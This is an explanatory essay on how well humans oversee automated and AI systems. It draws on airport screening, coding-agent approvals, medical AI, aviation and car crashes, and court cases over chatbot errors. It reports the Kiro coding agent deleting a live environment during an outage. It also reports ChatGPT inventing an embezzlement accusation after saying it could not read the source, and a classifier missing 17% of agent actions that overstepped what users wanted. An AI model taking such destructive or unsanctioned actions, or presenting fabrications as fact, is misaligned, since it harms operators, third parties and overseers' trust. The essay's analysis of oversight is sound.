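Airport security has used this idea for decades. Threat image projection software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software shows her that the threat was fake and records a hit. If she lets it through, she learns of the miss immediately. Her employer knows how many fake threats there were, so it can calculate a detection rate from ordinary work, which almost no other employer in this section can do.

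The fakes may also make screeners better at noticing real threats, by making targets less rare. In a laboratory experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

How much a planted error reveals depends on how closely it resembles a real one. An officer who deletes an absurd sentence has shown that she read it, but not that she would notice if the software attributed a threat made in a noisy room to the wrong person, an error that could help convict someone. Plausible errors would be a much better test, but also more dangerous, since a report with one left in it could end up as evidence. The software would have to restore the correct text before the officer could file the report, which is possible because it can keep a record of what it changed. The same approach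 might work for medical notes, with the same precaution.

Departments could also learn from the errors officers correct, but only if someone keeps the drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One was designed not to store them. Without the draft, nobody can later tell whether a mistake in the report came from the officer or the software, so the officer who signed the report will usually have to answer for the mistake. California now requires police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. Keeping drafts costs little and would let researchers count the errors officers caught and some of those they missed.

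### Coding agents

Coding agents write and run software, and many ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The company worried that people who approve request after request stop paying close attention.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous requests. Suppose users approve 9,300 of 10,000 requests, and ten of the 10,000 would do serious damage. Users could have refused all ten or approved all ten. A perfect reviewer would have refused only those ten and approved 99.9% of requests. To judge the users, Anthropic would need to know which requests they should have refused.

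Anthropic did publish error rates for its new "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The miss rate is substantial and the sample is small, but users can at least decide whether to accept that rate. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for people clicking "approve".

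Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped inspecting every step and learned to watch for signs of trouble, which would be a better use of their attention. They may also have been giving the agent harder tasks, which went wrong more often.

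#### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed in one of the company's cloud regions in China. The Financial Times reported two months later that the outage had lasted 13 hours. According to its sources inside Amazon, engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem, and Kiro had decided to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it.

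Amazon disputed the emphasis, calling the outage "user error, not AI error". By its account, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended because someone had misconfigured a role. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It added that the event affected one service in one region and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

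Amazon may be right that the permissions were wrong, but it built the agent, employed the engineer and ran the system that controlled the permissions. Even if the engineer made a mistake, calling the outage user error protects Kiro's reputation, much as blaming an operator does in Elish's account of moral crumple zones. According to the Financial Times, engineers' changes normally needed a second person's approval, but Kiro's hadn't needed it. If the lack of that check let one mistake bring down a service, relying on users to be more careful would have been an unreliable fix. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, so it evidently didn't rely on users' care alone.

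The only public accounts are from Amazon and unnamed employees, and the two sides disagree about what mattered. Neither says how often engineers had stopped Kiro from doing something similar.

### What months of checking do to people

The experiments were too short for boredom to set in or skills to fade, but two studies followed people at work for months.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026). An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on how it had behaved. The tutors reviewed these conversations afterwards, so they were checking a sample of the assistant's work rather than approving each answer.

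The tutors had plenty of freedom and considered the workload manageable, but they found the job repetitive and, above all, couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The lecturer wanted to establish how good the comments were before acting on them, so he used them to change the assistant only once, in the ninth week. The tutors welcomed the change but remained unsure whether their work mattered. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the job was gradually weakening the tutors' fitting intentions, and they had little causal power from the start.

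The researchers improved the interface along the way. Tutors particularly liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, for example by length, because they could pick the more interesting ones. This is a reasonable way to keep reviewers interested, but it means the sample is no longer random, so the university can't use it to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. Giving each tutor a few random conversations and letting her choose the rest would solve this.

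The study didn't measure how many errors the tutors found, and eight people at one university can't represent overseers in general. A doctor who reviews AI output about her own patient will probably find it easier to see the point of the review.

#### Detection after AI is taken away

Doctors can lose skills as well as interest. During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks for them. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

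In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had started using such software. They compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Sánchez reports that across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

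This is the best direct evidence that using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, but it isn't proof. Nobody assigned patients at random, and the patients examined without the software after the centres adopted it may have differed from those examined before. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate. The decline may reflect a lost habit of searching more than a lost skill, in which case they could probably reverse it quickly.

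Other studies are more encouraging. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with AI and 46.6% without it. However, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian study of the same question as the Polish one, notes that some recent studies of everyday use have cast doubt on such gains. Trainees may also learn from the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI performed better later.

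If both the Danish gain and the Polish loss are real, patients are better off as long as the software is running. The loss still matters for a design that relies on the doctor to find what the software misses. She has to find the unmarked growths herself, and the Polish results suggest that she may have become worse at this. That is an inference, because the Polish study did not measure how many growths doctors missed while the software was on.

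### Tools that act without case-by-case review

A few medical tools make some decisions without a doctor reviewing each one. The Lithuanian company Oxipit makes software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from the radiologist's list. People audit a sample of its reports, according to *Clinician in the AI Loop* by Hardian Health, which discloses that Oxipit is its client. Hardian Health argues that more manufacturers should gather enough evidence for clinicians to rely directly on their tools' output.

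In an independent Danish study published in Radiology in 2023, Plesner and colleagues tested Oxipit's software on 1,529 past X-rays from four hospitals. Specialists had judged 1,100 of them abnormal. The software would have cleared ten of these as normal, including one with a critical finding, giving it a sensitivity of 99.1%. The radiologists' original reports had missed about 28% of the abnormal X-rays and 6.5% of the critical ones. Some of the findings they left out may not have mattered to the patient's care, so the comparison may overstate the software's advantage.

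The software achieved this by clearing very few X-rays. It would have cleared 130, or 8.5% of the total, and left the rest to radiologists. Those 130 were 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and ten abnormal ones it missed. About one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was therefore abnormal, even though it caught 99.1% of all abnormal X-rays. That share was high because nearly three quarters of these hospital patients had something wrong with them. In a group of mostly healthy people, a much smaller share of the cleared X-rays would be abnormal.

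Skin Analytics, a British company, makes a program called DERM that assesses photographs of suspicious skin lesions and can discharge patients whose lesions look harmless. In 2025 NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments and technologies, recommended using it for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on people with black or brown skin. Researchers pooled earlier studies for NICE and found that DERM flagged about 96% of cancers and cleared about 65% of harmless lesions. If 60 of every 1,000 patients had cancer, DERM would discharge two or three of those 60 and about 610 of the patients without cancer. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many cancers dermatologists would miss and how long patients would otherwise wait.

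IDx-DR, the American program for diabetic eye disease, misses more. When the FDA authorised it in 2018, the agency reported that the program correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. About one in eight patients with more than mild disease would therefore get a false all-clear. After a negative result, the program recommends another screening in 12 months, which gives a second chance to find a disease that usually develops slowly. Many of these patients might otherwise have had no examination.

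| Tool | What it can decide alone | Disease it wrongly clears | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxipit's chest X-ray software | That an X-ray is normal | 0.9% of abnormal X-rays | Clears only the plainest cases; people audit a sample |
| DERM | That a skin lesion is harmless | About 4% of cancers | Specialists see the lesions it doesn't clear; hospitals collect further evidence |
| IDx-DR | Whether a diabetic patient needs to see an eye specialist | 12.6% of patients with more than mild disease | Repeat test after 12 months |

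These narrow tools all make errors, but their error rates are known because the makers couldn't point to a doctor who would catch the mistakes. Anyone deciding whether to use one can therefore compare its expected harm with that of the alternative. To make the same comparison for a scribe, a hospital would also need to know how many of the scribe's errors its doctors catch, and it usually doesn't.

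A tool's error rate can change after its trial, so somebody has to keep auditing it once it is in use. A small audit can be falsely reassuring. If one in 500 cleared X-rays is wrong, an auditor who rereads 300 has a 55% chance of finding no errors. She would have to reread about 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a hospital that clears 30,000 X-rays a year, that is one in 20, chosen at random.

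## Accident investigations and court rulings

Accident investigators and courts may spend years on a single failure, while an audit samples ordinary work. They can also demand documents that a company would not give a researcher. Their findings are some of the best evidence of what companies assumed users would notice, and of who was held responsible when users didn't.

### The pilots Boeing was counting on

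In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea. Less than five months later, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the plane's nose was dangerously high, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

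Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction as a case of the tail stabiliser moving by itself and correct it almost at once. Pilots already had a procedure for that problem, which is to switch off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser. US certification guidelines were based on a response within four seconds. Boeing therefore rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A more serious rating would have required stronger safeguards in the design.

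The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in 2019. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but hadn't simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, as it does before a stall, and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms. The Lion Air crew had probably never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. A US House committee later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

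In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the pilots in the first crash had causal power, since the switches were within reach, but very little epistemic access. The Ethiopian crew knew more, because regulators had described the problem after that crash. They switched off the motor, but the plane was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the stabiliser by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

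The crews also made mistakes. The Ethiopian pilots left the engines close to take-off power, which made the plane fly so fast, and the NTSB complained that Ethiopia's final report included too little about their performance. Indonesian investigators listed crew and maintenance errors among the causes of the first crash. A better crew might have saved either plane, but Boeing's design was safe only if nearly every crew responded well, including average crews performing worse than usual.

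The day before the first crash, the same Lion Air plane had the same fault with a different crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the motor and landed safely, but their report left out important details, including how they had regained control, and the airline sent the plane up again the next morning. Users who catch an error but don't report it fully can leave others unaware of the danger.

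After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of the procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Regulators were still relying on the reminder to pilots as a temporary safeguard when the second crash happened about three months later.

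The permanent fix made the design itself safer. MCAS now compares both sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It activates only once for each event, and its strength is limited so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. Pilots also had to train for the fault in a simulator before the MAX could return to service.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers, when estimating how pilots will respond to a fault, account for every alarm it would set off. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which ordered an expert review of the assumptions about pilots that are used in certification. The act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. AI tools have no general equivalent of these rules, as the FDA's exemption for decision support shows.

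Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot who had dealt with the FAA about training, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. According to the NTSB, she spent about a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash.

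The NTSB's findings about the car are at least as damning. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased its record of her earlier movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash, then waited another second before it began to slow the car. Uber had added this delay to prevent needless braking. Uber also kept the Volvo's own emergency braking off whenever the self-driving system was on. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the accident with the Volvo system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

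So Uber had removed two protections that didn't depend on a person and relied on Vasquez instead. It had also made her job harder by cutting the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months before the crash, so nobody else was there to notice that she was distracted. A camera filmed her, but managers rarely checked the footage.

Investigators concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. They listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of test drivers and its failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. They also mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's light regulation.

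In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB looks for every cause that someone could fix, and federal law keeps the agency's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages. A prosecutor, by contrast, has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, which is much easier when a video shows one person looking at a phone than when dozens of employees each made a defensible decision. That requirement is reasonable, but it means prosecutions will tend to produce what Elish calls moral crumple zones, even if prosecutors are careful and fair.

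I think Vasquez was to blame, at least for having a show on, if the test is what an ordinary conscientious person could have managed. Most people could leave their phone in a bag, even though hardly anyone could stay fully alert alone for hours in a car that almost never needs help. Her fault doesn't reduce Uber's. The company knew that people lose concentration in such jobs, and it removed the safeguards that would have mattered when she did.

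### A dropped phone and Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver is responsible for watching the road. In lawsuits over fatal crashes, Tesla has usually argued that the driver should have been paying attention. A California jury cleared the company in one such trial in 2023. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion*, Tesla had not yet faced a significant finding of liability in a litigated case when Benavides v. Tesla went to trial in July 2025.

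In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts of a fatal crash and decided what could go before the jury. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

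McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign. He also accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a message that its cruise control wouldn't brake while he was overriding it.

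But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and didn't brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and gave a visual alert, which was little help because he was looking at the floor.

Tesla's records showed that McGee was a poor supervisor. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often got around the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla said in the owner's manual that the steering feature was only for highways and similar roads. The car could detect what kind of road it was on, but Tesla let drivers use the feature on roads like this one anyway.

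#### How the judge dealt with the driver's fault

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee's negligence was the only legal cause of the crash. She refused, because an injury can have several causes, and a jury could reasonably find that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent. Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn anyone that driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom replied that the jury instead had to consider whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and Tesla's own publicity had suggested otherwise.

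Her second point applies to chatbots too. A company that advertises its model's expertise will find it harder to argue that users should have known when not to trust the model.

The evidence that Autopilot caused McGee's inattention was weaker. The claimants' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car, and that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confuses people. Tesla's survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Bloom excluded another expert's opinions on training and unfinished software because the expert hadn't explained them adequately.

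The experts on both sides agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds before it. But who can avoid harm most easily depends on the point in time considered. Five seconds before the crash, McGee only had to look up. Months earlier, Tesla could have made the lockouts last longer or switched the feature off on unsuitable roads, for every driver at once. A company that sells a thyroid program would be in a similar position if it did nothing after its logs showed a doctor approving every scan in two seconds.

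#### The verdict

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

The jury accepted most of what Tesla said about the driver and still held the company liable. It could do both because Florida lets juries divide fault by percentage. If jurors had been forced to blame either McGee or Tesla alone, many might well have chosen McGee. Dividing the fault also reduced the compensation Tesla owed, which the EU's new product liability rules wouldn't allow.

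Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict and said that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

#### The appeal

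Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

Business groups make the fullest case for Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). According to the brief, the claimants said the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The brief argues that none of these features was customary in 2019, so ordinary buyers wouldn't have expected them, and that the claimants named no car of the time that would have prevented the crash. It adds that such features have drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing, and the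 car behind may hit it. The brief also argues that a company may add no safety features if adding one exposes it to liability for leaving out others.

The point about braking is a good one, and Uber was trying to solve the same problem with its fatal one-second delay. The argument is weaker when applied to the block on unsuitable roads. The claimants say General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system this way. Tesla answers that Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needed stricter safeguards. But Autosteer already would not engage if the driver's seatbelt was unfastened, so Tesla didn't leave every safety decision to the driver.

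The brief also says that McGee "overrode every safety feature" of the car. The parties disputed this before trial. They agreed that he had overridden the speed limit and that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree, but disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking.

Tesla's supporters have a stronger case against the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on such awards, points out that Florida reserves them for conduct comparable to criminal manslaughter. It argues that this rules them out for a company that followed industry standards, kept improving its warnings and was less at fault than the driver. The foundation considers the case very similar to Tesla v. Banner, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in 2025 over another fatal Autopilot crash.

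Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. They want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The foundation says the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensatory damages.

| Possible result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
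|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $43 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensation | $43 million | $128 million | $170 million |
| Punitive damages limited to an equal amount | $43 million | $43 million | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | $43 million | None | $43 million |
| Tesla wins outright | None | None | None |

A cut in punitive damages would cost the victims a lot of money but would not change the finding on responsibility. Only a ruling that McGee was the sole cause, or that the car wasn't defective, would revive the defence that the driver should have been watching.

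### A reader who didn't believe the chatbot

That defence worked much better for OpenAI in Walters v. OpenAI. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, it summarised them correctly. When he gave it a link instead, ChatGPT first told him it couldn't open the document, then produced a summary anyway. It wrote that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group, but the real lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

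Riehl sat on the group's board and established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. He never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three separate reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong and had said it couldn't read the document. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it met the higher standard of fault that applies to public figures. Walters also hadn't suffered any harm, because the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it.

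The result seems right. The user had the knowledge, the time and the original document, and he caught the error before it hurt anyone, which is how the maker intended the system to work.

The ruling doesn't mean that a warning protects a developer whenever a chatbot invents an accusation. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, reads a false claim that he once stole from a charity, and hires someone else. The employer sees the same warning but has no document to compare the answer with, and the applicant may never learn why he didn't get the job. The judge's first reason relied on the warnings, but also on what Riehl in particular knew. A state trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

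In another American case, readers apparently did believe the AI. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI search summary containing the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked.

### Checking the sources in Germany

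Google's AI answers link to sources, so the company can argue that users can check them. A court in Munich rejected this argument on 28 May 2026.

The contrast with Walters comes partly from differences between American and German law. American defamation law generally requires a claimant to show that the defendant was at fault. In Germany, a person or company can usually get an order to stop a false and damaging statement without showing that anyone was careless, so a developer's efforts to reduce errors, which helped OpenAI in Georgia, matter much less in such cases. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how a campaign group was funded. The court treated Grok's statement as xAI's own.

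The remedy also matters. Walters sought damages without first asking OpenAI for a correction. An order to stop repeating a statement costs the developer much less than a large award, and it is easier to justify without proof of fault because it prevents further harm rather than compensating for past harm. But it comes only after someone has discovered the error, and the developer may struggle to ensure that a model never repeats the claim in different words.

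There are also good practical reasons to reject the argument about sources. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment which found that users often don't open an AI system's sources. More importantly, the person who can check the source isn't the person harmed by the false statement. A searcher who doesn't click loses very little, but the company he was reading about may lose a customer. Benavides and Angulo were in the same position as that company, since they couldn't make McGee look up. When errors harm third parties, users have less reason to check, and the victims never agreed to depend on those checks.

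Google has a reasonable point that links make an answer easier to check, and a developer that provides them deserves some credit. If courts ignored links, developers would have one less reason to include them. But a court could consider them when deciding how much a company should pay, without treating them as permission to publish false statements.

### A customer and his airline's chatbot

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the user was also the victim. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page that stated this rule.

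Air Canada refused to refund the difference and argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. It also suggested that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was right and another was wrong. He received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

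Moffatt, unlike Riehl, had no reason to suspect an error. He was asking an airline about its own rules on its own website, and nobody is better placed than Air Canada to know those rules. He could have checked the answer in a minute, far less time than Riehl spent, so he would have the weaker case if all that mattered were how easy the error was to catch. But a passenger who had to confirm every answer elsewhere would have no use for the chatbot.

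Moffatt sued the airline that deployed the chatbot, not the company that built it, and the tribunal treated the chatbot's answers like any other information on the airline's website. The ruling gives businesses a reason to test chatbots before customers use them. It came from a small-claims tribunal and sets no binding precedent, but a business would struggle to argue convincingly against it.

| Case | Who was supposed to catch the error | What made that difficult | Outcome |
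|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The pilots | Several alarms at once, and a system the first crew hadn't been told about | Boeing paid; a jury acquitted the one employee charged |
| Uber in Tempe | The test driver | A long, dull task with no partner, but also her own phone | The driver pleaded guilty; prosecutors didn't charge Uber |
| Benavides v. Tesla | The driver | His phone, misplaced trust in the car and no audible alarm | Jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla; appeal pending |
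| Walters v. OpenAI | The journalist | Very little, and he caught it | OpenAI won |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The passenger | No reason to doubt the airline's own website | Air Canada paid |

Lawyers who file invented citations almost always lose when they blame the chatbot. The cases in the table suggest this is because the lawyers had every means of checking its output but, unlike Riehl, didn't check.

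### Disputes that never reach a judgment

These cases show how investigators, juries and judges assigned responsibility and the reasons they gave. Because most disputes end in private settlements, the cases don't show how often users are blamed for errors they couldn't have caught. Uber, for example, settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

Tesla has settled many Autopilot cases. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes a September 2026 settlement over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire engine in California in 2023. Tesla argued that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. The judge found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and allowed the case to go to a jury, but Tesla settled before a jury could hear it. The terms are confidential.

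Settlements can badly distort the public record, and nobody outside the company being sued can tell in which direction. Suppose 100 people sue a company, and 40 of them have strong cases. If the company settles those 40 and wins 57 of the other 60 at trial, it can truthfully say that it wins 95% of its trials, although it paid in 43 of the 100 disputes. The bias can also run the other way if a company quickly and cheaply settles the cases it is least able to defend, then goes to trial only over the largest claims.

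Many AI errors never lead to a dispute. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and could bring his case to a tribunal without a lawyer. A passenger without the screenshot would probably have given up. A patient may never find out that an AI tool contributed to a missed diagnosis.

Companies also hold much of the evidence. The claimants in Benavides sought data and video that the car recorded just before the crash. Tesla repeatedly denied having them until the claimants' forensic expert recovered them, according to Michigan Public (2025). Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, but Electrek reports that the judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. McGee's confession, by contrast, was available within minutes because he made it on a recorded emergency call. Early accounts of an accident will often focus on the user's mistake because it is the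 easiest part to prove.

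## Studies of whom people blame

The Benavides jury divided the fault between one driver and one company after a full trial, but a single verdict can't show what makes people blame the human or the machine. Researchers can test this by giving hundreds of people short descriptions of an accident that differ in one detail, such as whether an AI tool raised an alert, and comparing their judgments. The descriptions leave out most of what a jury would hear, and nobody has to pay damages based on their answers.

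### Drivers and their cars

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) ran five experiments about a car that kills a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had two drivers, either of which could be a person or a machine. One drove, and the other was meant to monitor the first and correct its mistakes. Participants rated each driver on 100-point scales.

When the monitor wrongly took over and steered a car on a safe course into the pedestrian, participants mainly blamed the monitor, whether it was a person or a machine. When the first driver instead stayed on a deadly course and the monitor did nothing, both had failed, but participants in the first experiment, 786 Americans, rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine for blame and for causing the death.

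There is fairly direct evidence that adding a person to a system can reduce the blame on the machine and its maker, even if the machine does exactly the same thing. When one machine drove and another monitored it, the machine that drove scored 68 for blame, but it scored only 57 when a person monitored it instead and made the same mistake. In the second experiment, a fully automated car scored 76 and a car with a human monitor scored 60.

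The size of the effect is much less certain. The gap between person and machine was 11 points among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles about the crash. When the polling company YouGov repeated that experiment with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, the gap was 2.6 points. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what jurors think. Awad and Levine worry that juries will let carmakers off too lightly and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary. A gap of less than three points isn't a strong reason for such rules, though there may be other good reasons.

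Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found a far larger gap. They recruited 250 people to read about a car that drives itself for a long time without trouble, then meets something it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. She fails to, and the car crashes. In one version she had been watching the road. In the others she had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news, or her mind had wandered. On a 100-point scale of responsibility, participants rated the driver about 56 points higher than the manufacturer and 65 higher than the car.

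Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but this didn't make them hold her less responsible. They also made little distinction between the driver who read the news and the one whose mind wandered. That seems unfair, because an ordinary conscientious driver can choose not to read the news but can't always stop her mind from wandering.

However, Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was, and deliberately used the word broadly enough to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Someone who gave the driver 90 points may have meant only that watching the road was her job. Many participants gave roughly this explanation, saying that she had chosen to use the car or that the manual told her what to do.

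The researchers also didn't tell participants how badly people supervise automation, and most participants had little or no experience driving such a car. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held the driver less responsible.

### Overruling a correct alert

Jurors may judge a doctor more harshly for missing something that an AI tool found. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues in which 1,334 people acted as jurors. Roughly half read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the rest about one who missed a cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case. The table shows how many participants decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

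| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

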